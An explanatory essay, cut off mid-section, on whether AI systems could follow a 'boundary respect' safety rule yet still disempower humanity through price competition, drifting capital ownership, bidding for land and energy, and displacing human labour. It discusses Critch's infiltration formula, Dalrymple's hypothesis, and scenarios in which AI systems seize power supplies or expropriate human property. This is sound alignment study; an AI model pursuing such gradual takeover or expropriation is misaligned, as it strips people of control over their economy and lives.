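# Can society be transformed and humanity disempowered without any boundary being crossed?

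## What boundary respect allows and what it forbids

Boundary respect is a proposed safety rule for powerful AI systems. A system that follows it doesn't interfere with people's bodies, minds, property or organizations unless those people or organizations give permission. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of its appeal is that engineers only have to say where one person ends and the rest of the world begins, and keep AI systems on their own side of that line, without having to define a good life or a good society.

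The rule clearly forbids many of the worst things an AI system could do, including killing people. It is less clear whether AI systems could follow the rule at every step and still take over most of a society's work, trade, culture and administration, leaving people with no real say in what happens next.

Suppose a freelancer translates contracts and manuals from Portuguese into English, and an AI translation service enters her market at a small fraction of her price. The company behind it describes the product honestly, never touches her computer and takes nothing that belongs to her. Her customers find the cheaper translations good enough and leave one after another until she has none. Most people would say that she has suffered a loss but that nobody has trespassed on her.

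Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to steer the economy, culture and states they live in. It is gradual when it happens through many ordinary steps rather than a sudden seizure of power. One translator without customers is far from disempowerment, but her case is useful because it is small enough to check exactly against the rule.

### Where the proposal comes from

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series of posts he began in 2022. He uses "boundary" to mean something like a membrane, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings and whose location is not just a matter of the system's own opinion. His examples in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) include a cell membrane, human skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border.

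Critch came to boundaries through bargaining theory, which studies how parties settle on one of many possible deals. The standard solutions need a "disagreement point", the payoff each party gets if the talks fail. Critch observes that this fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from what happens during the talks. For many people that protection is a home, together with norms against threats and trespass. Someone who can go home and do her own thing will walk away from a deal that is worse for her than doing so.

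The translator still has that home, and nobody has broken into it. But the value of walking away depends on what she can then earn, which has fallen to nothing. Boundaries protect her fallback against attack, but not against this loss of value.

Critch also thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether the boundaries of the human body and mind hold, along with those around the territories and computer networks of human civilization.

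Chris Lakin, in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), treated boundaries (Lakin prefers "membranes") as a candidate for the first morality to build into a powerful AI system. "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the smallest version that does the job. Lakin proposed boundaries because violating them seems to explain why a range of actions are bad when the reason is otherwise hard to pin down, and because boundary violation looks possible to write as an algorithm.

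David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, made the most exact claim in support of the rule. In December 2022 he proposed the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which Lakin quotes in *Safety first*. "Deontic" means that it concerns prohibitions. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features of possible futures, each scored 0 or below, that meets three conditions. Humans can understand the features, known science makes it feasible to keep them all at 0, and a future in which they all stay near 0 is very probably existentially safe. One feature might be the boundary violations that a particular person suffers, scored 0 for none and lower for more or worse ones. Dalrymple compares this to a sound engineer who understands nothing about music but can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

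The target here is survival. Dalrymple looks for a property somewhere between two extremes, "Don't Kill Everyone" at the bottom and everything that humanity would endorse on ideal reflection at the top. A future in which everybody lives, unharmed and without influence, meets the bottom standard. So the hypothesis could be true, and AI systems could satisfy it, in a disempowered society. According to a summary of his plan that Lakin reproduces, Dalrymple was optimistic about keeping things safe for a few weeks, until a better solution turned up. Losing an economy to competition takes years, and the same summary warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

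Dalrymple did not expect boundaries to be enough on their own either. The rule would help against violence and pandemics, but probably not against cancer, since a tumour grows inside the boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple agrees that designers would have to specify clean air, clean water and a few other goods separately. He would also like a rule against excluding humans from cooperation, which he calls his most ambitious aim. In his 2022 sketch of a "night watchman", an AI system that only guards a baseline of security, he likewise counts both boundary violations and lack of baseline access to natural resources for each citizen. The watchman's score is that of the worst-off citizen. Lakin, who quotes the sketch, disagrees with implementing the idea by telling an AI system to minimize violations.

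Others doubt the hypothesis altogether. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* contains the objection that no finite list of prohibitions ensures existential safety, and that an AI system following "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead humanity into a dystopia. As stated, this is only an assertion. To be convincing, it needs a mechanism by which things could go badly wrong without anyone's boundary being crossed, and price competition is an obvious one to try.

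Dalrymple took his wider plan into publicly funded research as the founding director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a budget of about £50 million over three years, according to the dialogue with Lakin. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, ARIA says that because of the pace of frontier AI, the programme will broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of investing in specialised AI systems that use it. ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI* lists the part meant to support a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI as cancelled. That part would probably have tested a specification like boundary respect, and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis remains unproven. The programme continues, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview describes a focus on cybersecurity and tools for mathematical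 assurance, with Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical advisor.

Dalrymple's public warnings have come to resemble the translator's story. In January 2026 he told the *Guardian*, as Mint reported in *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that humans would be "outcompeted in all of the domains that we need to be dominant in" to keep control of their civilization. Whether boundary respect applies to being outcompeted depends on what counts as a boundary.

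### Critch's definition, step by step

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) supplies the mathematics. Critch treats the world as a series of moments, each of which depends, with some randomness, only on the moment before. He then divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts that leave nothing out and count nothing twice:

- V, the interior, which Critch calls the viscera. For the translator this is her body's inner workings, her memory, her skill and her plans.
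- A, the active part of the boundary, which the interior mainly controls. These are her actions, such as the words she types and the quotes she sends.
- P, the passive part of the boundary, which the environment mainly controls. These are her perceptions, such as the prices on her screen.
- E, the environment: her customers, the AI company and its servers, the weather and everything else.

Across a perfect boundary, the outside affects the interior only through P, and the interior affects the outside only through A. Critch calls this an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a layer between two sides such that, once an observer knows the layer's state, observing one side gives no further information about the other. Critch's version is "directed" because it has separate inward and outward channels, and "approximate" because real boundaries leak. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries»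 with Markov blankets* models the same arrangement as two chains with the boundary between them, one for a human and one for her environment, where each influences its own state from moment to moment.

Infiltration measures the inward leak. With primes for the next moment, the leak at any one moment is

I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

The symbol I stands for mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X and Y provide about each other to someone who already knows Z. Suppose an observer knows the translator's interior, her actions and everything she perceives at this moment. The formula gives the number of bits by which also knowing the rest of the world would improve the observer's forecast of her interior and actions a moment later. If the number is 0, the world affects her only through her perceptions.

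Critch combines the moments into one figure for a whole stretch of time but leaves the method open. It could be an average, an average with less weight on later moments, or the maximum. The mirror-image quantity, exfiltration, is I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E). It measures how much information leaks from her interior into the world by routes other than her actions, as would happen if software read her thoughts.

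Infiltration also affects choice. Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. It describes how a person decides what to do next, given only who she is, what she is doing and what she perceives. A decision rule can describe her perfectly only if infiltration is 0, because otherwise something outside the rule's inputs also influences her next move. This formalizes the core of the idea that respecting a boundary means leaving a person to decide for herself. Critch adds that how accurately a rule describes a person does not measure how well she decides. A translator who sees the new competitor's price, panics and spends her savings on advertising is still deciding for herself in this sense.

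In a living system, the boundary and the interior must also together carry out a decision process that sustains the whole system, including the process itself. This condition separates living systems from stones, which have surfaces too.

### A hidden coin and a posted price

A fair coin in the environment shows what the formula counts. Suppose somebody has secretly fitted the translator with a device that tosses the coin and moves her hand so that she accepts the next job on heads and declines it on tails. Neither her plans nor anything on her screen reveals the result. An observer who knows V, A and P can only guess at the coin, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing what she does next removes all of that uncertainty, so the infiltration is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

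Now suppose the AI company tosses the same coin to set its price, 10 cents a page on heads and 20 cents on tails, and posts it where the translator reads it. At 20 cents she thinks she can still compete and takes the next job. At 10 cents she gives up and declines. Her action follows the coin as closely as before, but the observer knows her perceptions, and so already knows how the coin fell and learns nothing more about it from her action. The infiltration is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. The earlier moment, when the coin has landed but the price has not yet appeared on her screen, also contributes nothing, because the coin then changes only what she will perceive next, and the formula counts only changes to V and A.

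Influence can also be partial. If the hidden device makes her accept with a probability of 75% on heads and 25% on tails, the observer who sees her action still has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

| Case | Uncertainty about the coin before her action | Uncertainty after it | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden device moves her hand | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Hidden device tilts her choice to 75% or 25% | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
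| Company posts its price and she reads it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Company posts a lie on heads, nothing on tails | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Undercutting the translator therefore passes the test no matter how much she loses, because the formula doesn't include her income. The infiltration is 0 bits whether the company cuts its price by 10% and takes one of her customers or cuts it by 99% and takes all of them. The customers' boundaries are also intact, since they too saw a price and responded to it.

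More surprisingly, the lie in the last row adds no infiltration, because it reaches the translator through her eyes like any other message. At least under this definition, anyone who wants AI systems to be honest has to ask for honesty separately. Critch's informal examples are stricter. *«Boundaries», Part 1* describes a man who keeps his violent thoughts about a friend to himself. It treats his silence as an information boundary that shields the friend from a sense of threat. Spoken words can evidently cross that kind of boundary, which has no counterpart in the later formula.

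The formula can also miss outright coercion, because mutual information depends on how uncertain the environment is to begin with. If the hidden coin lands heads 90% of the time, the leak falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. At 99% it is 0.08 bits, and at 100% it is 0. A device that moves the translator's hand in the same way every day therefore scores 0, although it clearly violates her boundary. A natural repair is to compare what she would do if somebody set the coin to heads with what she would do if they set it to tails. This follows the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Critch already draws on. The comparison would identify the device as a violation. It still wouldn't count undercutting her price as one, because if her screen stays the same, changing the coin on the company's server makes no difference to what she does next, so the verdict on undercutting doesn't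 depend on this defect in the formula.

The verdict on price competition also doesn't depend on how we combine moments, though other verdicts do. If 1 bit leaks in one moment out of a thousand, the average leak is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. A year of price competition comes to 0 by any method.

Nobody could calculate these numbers for an actual person. Critch stresses that V, A, P and E are not summaries and together describe literally everything in the world. He expects any decision rule to be somewhat wrong about any real system, since sunlight and viruses get in whether or not the system lets them in. A working version of boundary respect would need a threshold, and it is unclear who should set it. A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple asks how much of a toxin you may feed someone before it counts as a violation, giving as examples the carbon dioxide in your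 breath and then a little alcohol.

### Crossings that people consent to

Surgery gets inside the body by a route other than perception, so it counts as a large amount of infiltration under Critch's formula. A rule against all boundary crossings would forbid surgery, so the rule has to forbid only violations, meaning crossings that the person has not allowed through her own decision process.

Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it, using the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up. If Alex does so while leaving Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, a boundary has been crossed but not violated. Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without some way to represent the agreement, he says,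 an overzealous boundary-protector would block the blade and the patient could do nothing about it.

He calls the missing piece "boundary protocols", of which asking permission is an everyday example. Dalrymple thinks such protocols would be strictly better than boundaries alone if Critch could work them out, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. The formula for infiltration measures crossings but not whether anybody agreed to them. Until somebody formalizes consent, people will have to use ordinary judgement to apply the "unless invited" half of boundary respect.

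Consent makes the rule more permissive, sometimes uncomfortably so. Suppose the translator, with no customers and the rent due, accepts an offer from the same AI company to install monitoring software on her computer and record how she works. She would have refused before the service arrived. Now she reads the terms and agrees, and her decision process is working normally. On Critch's account, there is no violation. His test is whether her decision rule is operating, and it takes her alternatives as given, even though the company's own prices have removed some of them. The rule could require more for consent, such as a tolerable alternative, but it would then have to cover people's circumstances as well as their boundaries.

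### Three readings of a boundary

So far the boundary has been informational, a matter of which influences reach the translator by way of her perceptions. The word has two other common readings in this literature. One is bodily and puts the line at the skin. The other is legal and puts it around whatever the law says is hers, which is closer to what Critch has in mind when he mentions the fence around a family's yard. The readings disagree in places:

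| What the AI company does | Informational reading | Bodily reading | Legal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs her coffee | Violation | Violation | Violation of the law, though not of property |
| Alters the drafts on her laptop | Violation only if the laptop counts as part of her | No violation | Violation |
| Tricks her into paying a false invoice | No violation | No violation | Violation, since fraud takes money that is legally hers |
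| Buys her office building and lets her lease run out | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Takes all her customers by charging less | No violation | No violation | No violation |

The laptop shows that whether a boundary has been crossed can depend on where it is drawn. Critch's mathematics works for any division of the world into four parts, and he says that the parts need not match physically distinct regions of space. A translator's interior could end at her skin or include her notes, glossaries and email account. Critch also requires that the system make decisions that keep itself going, which rules out some divisions but still leaves more than one.

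With property, people settle where the boundaries lie by convention. The commenter on the same dialogue points out that property rights and the sovereignty of towns vary widely because they depend on culture, local law and custom. The commenter sees this as an advantage, since developers could build AI systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects. But this dependence on law is a problem for anyone who wants a firm safety guarantee. Medieval guilds often held exclusive rights to a trade in their town, and under that kind of law taking the translator's customers would be a violation, while under modern law it is competition. On the legal reading, then, boundary respect protects people exactly as far as their law does, and whoever can change the law can change what counts as a violation.

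On Critch's account, organizations have boundaries too. *«Boundaries», Part 1* describes a workplace as a kind of living system made up of several people and the conventions between them, and it treats states the same way. Dalrymple is concerned first with humans, but he accepts that the idea may extend to some degree to nations and institutions. A translation agency's interior would be its staff, records and internal discussions, its actions would be bids and deliveries, and its perceptions would be orders, complaints and market prices. An AI system would be infiltrating the agency if it broke into the server and rewrote the accounts, but not if it outbid the agency for every contract.

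An AI system that the agency's managers bought to replace its staff translators wouldn't cross the agency's boundary either, because the agency let it in through its normal decision process. The translators' boundaries also stay intact, because they learn of their dismissal through perception, by reading a letter. Applying the rule to organizations does extend its protection, but mainly to those who make decisions on an organization's behalf.

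In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch also applies the idea to humanity as a whole, which he describes as a living system that ought to keep perpetuating itself, with AI systems that respect this and hopefully help. If humanity has its own boundary, perhaps something could violate it without violating any individual's. But it is hard to say what would count as humanity's perceptions, or whether an AI system that runs a power grid at a government's request is inside or outside humanity. Until those questions are answered, the test can't be applied to humanity.

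### What a living system needs from outside

Proposals for boundary respect tend to leave out half of Critch's account of survival. Besides the decision rule, which covers a system's interior, he defines a "situation rule" for its surroundings, which takes A, P and E and returns probabilities for the next P and E. This rule describes how the world responds to what the system does. For the system to last, the world has to keep responding in ways that leave both rules valid. Critch describes such an environment as sufficiently hospitable and suggests that this condition could define having a niche, an idea he notes he had discussed earlier in connection with jobs and work/life balance.

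The translator's niche includes people who will pay for translations. Suppose she spends $2,500 a month and has $15,000 in savings when her last customer leaves. She can carry on for six months. Infiltration is 0 bits in each of those months, so its average and maximum over them are also 0. Then she closes the business. The business, a living system in Critch's sense, has ended even though nothing got inside it except through what she read and answered. She lives on with whatever work, family or public support she can find, all of which belong to her niche as a person. Disempowerment depends on whether that wider niche survives, not on whether her business does.

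So zero infiltration is only one of the conditions for survival in Critch's theory. Another is a hospitable environment, which a safety rule that only forbids boundary violations leaves out. Adding this condition to the rule is hard because ordinary competition also makes environments less hospitable. When two translators bid for the same contract, for example, the winner makes the other's niche a little worse. If AI systems had to leave every niche unchanged, they could hardly trade with anyone.

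Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offers a standard that is more about the niche than the membrane. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he defines autonomy roughly as not relying on others. One might test for it by asking whether a person or group can survive and pursue its plans even when others act against it. The translator had little autonomy in this sense before the AI service arrived, since a handful of customers could have ruined her at any time, and she has less now, although her infiltration score was 0 throughout. Dalrymple's night watchman covers somewhat more than the boundary, because it also counts a citizen's shortfall in natural resources. It would keep her supplied with air and water, but it would not bring back her customers.

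## Economic competition and losses that arrive through prices

The translator lost her customers without anybody touching her or her property. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a gain or loss that one party's dealings cause to others only by changing prices. When the AI company and her customers agree on 10 cents a page, the going rate for translation falls, and she is poorer although she took no part in the deal. She can also lose as a buyer if the company rents the other floors of her building, because office space nearby becomes scarcer and her rent goes up.

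Other side effects reach people without going through prices, as when factory smoke gets into the neighbours' lungs. Economists call these technological externalities. Many familiar ones, such as smoke and poisoned water, are also boundary crossings, but a traffic jam delays other drivers without getting inside any of them. A price change alone, as in the translator's case, adds no infiltration.

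### Why economists usually call price effects harmless

Suppose the translator used to earn $2,500 a month by selling 100 pages at $25 each. Her customers now buy the same pages from the AI service for $10 in total, so they save $2,490. She loses $2,500, but if she uses the freed hours for other work worth $1,500, her net loss is $1,000. The company takes in $10 and spends, say, $5 on computing, so it gains $5. The net gain across all of them is $1,495 a month.

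That figure is the value of her freed time minus the cost of the computing. The price drops out because somebody else keeps every dollar she no longer receives. Economists therefore usually treat pecuniary externalities as harmless in total, however much they hurt particular people. In *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter When Contingent Claims Markets Are Incomplete*, Lee and Zeckhauser call this principle central to the effective operation of a market economy and credit Tibor Scitovsky with demonstrating it in 1954.

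The example depends on her finding other work. If nobody will pay for her time, the same calculation gives a loss of $5, not counting the value to her of her leisure or any extra translation people order at the lower price.

When economists call losses that arrive through prices "harmless in total", they usually mean that the economy is Pareto efficient, so nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. An economy in which AI-run firms own nearly everything and people own next to nothing can be efficient in this sense.

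### When a price change does real damage

The principle fails when people can't insure themselves. Suppose that some years ago the translator and her customers had thought there was an even chance that AI would make the price of translation collapse. She might have offered them a contract in which they would pay her $1,000 a month if the price collapsed and she would pay them $1,000 a month if it didn't. Both sides could have liked this, since it would have steadied her income and their costs. But she had nowhere to buy such a contract. Economists call markets incomplete when contracts like this are missing.

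Geanakoplos and colleagues explain in *Generic inefficiency of stock market equilibrium* why it matters whether markets are complete. With complete markets, people trade risks until an extra dollar in any possible future has the same relative worth to all of them. A small price change therefore moves money between people who value it equally, and the effects on welfare cancel. With incomplete markets and at least two goods, these effects generally don't cancel. For example, when translation gets cheaper, money moves from a translator who needs it for rent to companies that barely notice the saving.

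The best-known general result comes from *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), in which Greenwald and Stiglitz found that when information is imperfect, markets rarely reach even the best outcome possible given that limitation. Some tax could almost always make somebody better off and nobody worse off. For instance, a tax on AI translation might keep human translators' rates from falling so far and partly replace the missing insurance.

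This gives governments an economic reason to interfere with competition even when no competitor has wronged anyone. It doesn't specify how large the tax should be, and a government that guesses badly could make things worse. The theorem also concerns welfare, not control. Even with the ideal tax, people might be well insured and still own a shrinking share of the economy.

### What the law lets a competitor do

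Lawmakers and philosophers noticed long ago that competition hurts people, and many chose to permit it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. Chapter V addresses a difficulty for this principle, which is that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. Mill replies that society admits "no right, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to escape this kind of suffering, and that it intervenes only against force, fraud and treachery.

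That is close to boundary respect with a rule of honesty added. But Mill defends the exemption because he thinks mankind does better when people pursue their aims undeterred by such losses. He also calls trade a social act, which society has the authority to regulate, and says that the case for free trade rests on different grounds from the case for personal liberty. By his own reasoning, the exemption would need a new defence if competition stopped serving people in general.

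English judges tested the principle in *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow & Co*. A group of shipowners wanted to keep the China tea trade to itself, so it paid rebates to merchants who shipped only with its members. When the Mogul company sent ships to Hankow in 1885, the group sent its own and cut freight rates until the business was ruinous for Mogul. It also threatened to drop agents who worked for Mogul.

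Mogul sued for conspiracy and lost, first in the Court of Appeal in 1889 and then in the House of Lords, in a decision reported in 1892. Lord Justice Bowen accepted that traders may not use fraud, intimidation or obstruction against a rival, but he held that they may deliberately undercut one. He wrote that requiring traders to avoid any act meant to win business at others' expense would be "a strange and impossible counsel of perfection".

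Antitrust law does more than protect boundaries. The Sherman Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1890 while the Mogul litigation was still under way, outlawed monopolization and agreements in restraint of trade. Two firms that secretly fix a price break the law even though their customers simply see the price and pay it. Regulators can stop a merger that both companies want. These rules limit what firms may do to a market, whether or not anyone crosses the boundary of a person or a firm.

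Antitrust authorities would still give the translator little help, because they try to keep markets competitive and hers already is. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, a firm that accuses a rival of predatory pricing has to show that the rival priced below cost and had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later. An AI service that really is cheap to run could undercut her while still charging more than its costs, so a claim against it would fail.

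### Outbidding people for land and energy

AI-run firms can also compete with people as buyers, because computing takes land and electricity that people need too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which could make necessities unaffordable even as total output grows. They draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the idea that AI may replace most human labour, but the claim about necessities is their own.

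This could happen even to people whose incomes are rising. Suppose a household spends 20% of its income on rent, food and energy, and its income grows by 3% a year, while demand from AI-run firms pushes up the price of those necessities by 10% a year. After ten years the same rent, food and energy take 39% of the household's income, and by the 25th year they cost more than all of it, even though the income has doubled. These rates are invented, but the same would happen at other rates if the prices of necessities grew faster than incomes for long enough.

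Every extra dollar of rent goes to an owner. If people own all the land and power stations, AI demand makes humanity as a whole richer while hurting those who rent. Owning a home protects people less than it might seem to, because most of the value of an ordinary house lies in the building and in being near other people, as Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

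Trammell and Patel also suggest that this squeeze may be slow to arrive. Natural resources, excluding the value of urban locations, earn only about 5% of the world's income, and they see few signs of a rebound. They expect the share to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Local shortages could hurt people much earlier, but a general shortage of necessities seems to require an economy far larger than today's.

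### How ownership can drift away from people

The bidding would matter more if AI-run firms kept their profits. Today an AI system can't legally own anything, and a firm that uses AI for every decision still belongs to its shareholders. But some AI-run firms could have no human owners, for example if the law allowed AI systems to hold property, or if the firms belonged to foundations that never paid anything out.

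Suppose people own 99% of all capital and their holdings grow by 3% a year, while AI-run firms own 1% and theirs grow by 10%. The two holdings are equal when 99 × 1.03^t = 1.10^t, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03), or about 70 years.

| Year | Human capital | Capital of AI-run firms | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 207 | 11 | 95% |
| 50 | 434 | 117 | 79% |
| 70 | 784 | 790 | 50% |
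| 100 | 1,903 | 13,781 | 12% |

By year 70, people are nearly eight times as rich as when they started. No one takes anything from them in any year, and their capital never falls. The decline in their share of ownership is easy to miss, since they still own 95% of everything after 25 years.

People's share of wealth can shrink even if AI-run firms are no better at investing. Suppose both groups earn 10% a year, but people spend 7% of their wealth annually on living expenses while the firms reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows by 3% a year and the firms' wealth by 10%. A person could own shares in every company in the world and still fall behind because they have to spend some of their wealth to live.

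In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, AI researcher Beren Millidge gives several reasons why people might earn lower returns as well. He compares humanity to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who started with little. Landowners couldn't easily invest in everything that was about to grow, because many of the best businesses were small, private or not yet founded. They also knew less than the industrialists about what a factory on their land would earn, so they couldn't charge rents that captured all the gain.

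Millidge argues that the original owners' share eventually shrinks toward zero if any of the value from each round of investment goes to newcomers. If newcomers get 1% each round, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. He suspects that incumbents today capture less than 50% of the value, and even at 50%, five rounds would leave them with about 3%.

This calculation assumes that value flows only from people to AI-run firms. If 1% of what those firms own also returned to people each round, through taxes or trade, the human share would settle at 50% instead of heading towards zero. A commenter on the essay objects that people wouldn't be at an informational disadvantage if AI agents served their human owners faithfully. Their position would be like that of the aristocrats if they had employed industrialists devoted to enriching them. Other commenters dispute the history. Some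 note that the heirs of European nobles are still rich, and others that most noble families vanished from the record of large landowners.

Faithful agents would let people earn the same returns as a firm without owners, but people would still have to spend some of their income on living expenses, which such a firm doesn't have.

### Whether a smaller share means less power

A falling share of wealth may not matter much for buying things that factories can keep producing. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly take a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing, even if others owned galaxies. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter compares people to South Korea, which is poorer per head than the United States but grew rich by trading with it.

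Land is different, because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose people and AI-run firms each spend the same fraction of their wealth on 100 acres. The land then divides in proportion to wealth, so people hold 99 acres at the start, 50 after 70 years and 12 after a century, even though they are by then 19 times as rich as they were at the start. Owners can refuse to sell, so renters would be affected first.

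People's influence over the economy also depends partly on their relative wealth. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay prosperous while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. Almost all economic activity might end up serving AI operations. They consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer use those resources for their own ends.

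A group's share of capital is only evidence of how much power it has. Voters can tax people much richer than themselves, and majority shareholders can fail to control their managers. Millidge expects managers to be harder to control when they are AI systems that work faster than their investors can follow. People might then lose control while still owning the 95% shown in the table.

### Who would own capital after full automation

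Trammell and Patel start from a world in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good or service, or a close substitute. Almost all income then goes to the owners of capital. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of capital, differing only in how much they owned, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

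Wealth is expected to become more concentrated. Company shares are even more concentrated than wealth in general, and private firms, which ordinary savers can rarely invest in, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Rich people also tend to save more and earn higher returns. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the most patient investors among those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Most people could therefore lose their economic influence even if AI systems never owned anything.

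Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that investors can't escape it by moving. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) addresses two of their economic claims: that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that such a tax is essentially the only way to contain inequality.

Other critics ask why the owners would be human. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit cites Millidge and predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero. Mowshowitz observes that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as a growing class of owners but leave out AI systems. Trammell and Patel's own argument supports his point, because if capital ends up with whoever saves most and spends least, an AI-run firm with no owners to pay is a strong candidate to hold it.

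Mowshowitz also doubts that powerful AI systems would respect human property claims for long. Unlike a gradual change in shares, seizing property would violate boundaries on the legal reading, so this is a separate worry.

### Whether secure property rights are enough

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care less about AI systems' values than about whether those systems obey the law. His post *Prefer Law to Values* compares the distant future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the locals to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves using the same law that protects people, Hanson expects human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in that future, though not a central one.

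*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* examines Hanson's claim, beginning with the natural objection that powerful AI systems would take a person's property whenever it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person might produce. Its author nevertheless became somewhat more sympathetic to Hanson.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own would hesitate to expropriate people, for fear that they might be next. In an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that AI systems would come to rely on the property system and lose a great deal if it collapsed. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems could agree to take human property while respecting each other's, just as wealthy groups without power have often had their property taken.

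Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the most developed version of the case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose that advanced AI systems have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Without these rights, they argue, people and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, a side that succeeds in a surprise attack gets 5,000, while each side gets 1,000 if both attack.

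Enforceable contracts let both sides trade repeatedly, with each gaining 3 per round. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more than it would have from the surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which counts later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the parties are very patient. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better.

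Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that, in the long run, people must also still have labour that AI systems want, because trade in existing resources lasts only until those resources have changed hands. If energy limits AI systems, and people use energy to live, they say AI systems would have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". In a market where the law holds, wealthy AI-run firms could buy the power supply instead.

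The peace in this model also depends on AI systems accumulating resources gradually rather than all at once. Secure property rights would therefore protect what people own while allowing the shift in ownership to continue. Hanson's retirees accept this, since he promises them comfort but not control. They will stay comfortable only if their savings keep up with local prices.

According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. Even if AI systems always respect property, these people can pay for food and housing only with wages or money that others choose to give them.

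## Labour displacement and the price of human work

People who own little live on wages, so their prospects depend on what their work is worth once machines can do it. The translator lost her trade to an AI service but could look for other work. If machines can do nearly every job, she will have to compete with them in almost any work she looks for.

### What happens to wages when a machine can do the job

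If a machine can fully replace a worker, its cost sets a ceiling on the worker's wage. Suppose a parcel company pays a clerk $100 a day to handle complaints, and a machine that does the same work costs $120 a day. The company keeps the clerk. If the machine's price drops to $80, the company will keep her only if she accepts $80 or less.

She might refuse the cut and become a driver, if machines can't drive yet. Other clerks do the same, and their arrival pulls drivers' wages down, which economists call the displacement effect. But the company can now handle complaints more cheaply, so it lowers its prices, ships more parcels and needs more drivers. This pushes drivers' wages up, which is called the productivity effect. Profits from the new machines also attract investment, and more vans and warehouses make each driver more valuable. For about two centuries, the effects that raise wages have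 mostly outweighed the one that lowers them, because there was always other work for people to do.

Now suppose machines can do everything a person can, and living costs are $10 a day.

| Cost of a machine doing one person's daily work | Highest possible wage | After living costs |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | Up to $190 left |
| $20 | $20 | Up to $10 left |
| $2 | $2 | At least $8 short |

In the last row, everyone who wants a job could have one and still not earn enough to live on. A minimum wage of $10 wouldn't help, because employers would rent machines instead of hiring people.

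The table assumes that living costs stay at $10. If machines also grow the food and build the houses, necessities should get cheaper, and if living costs fell to $1 a day, even a wage of $2 would be enough. But cheap machine labour doesn't create more land. The danger is greatest if AI-run firms bid up the prices of land and energy while machine labour gets cheaper.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

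Economists often respond to worries about machines by invoking comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to David Ricardo. A person has a comparative advantage in an activity if she gives up less of other things to do it than another party would, even if that party is better at everything.

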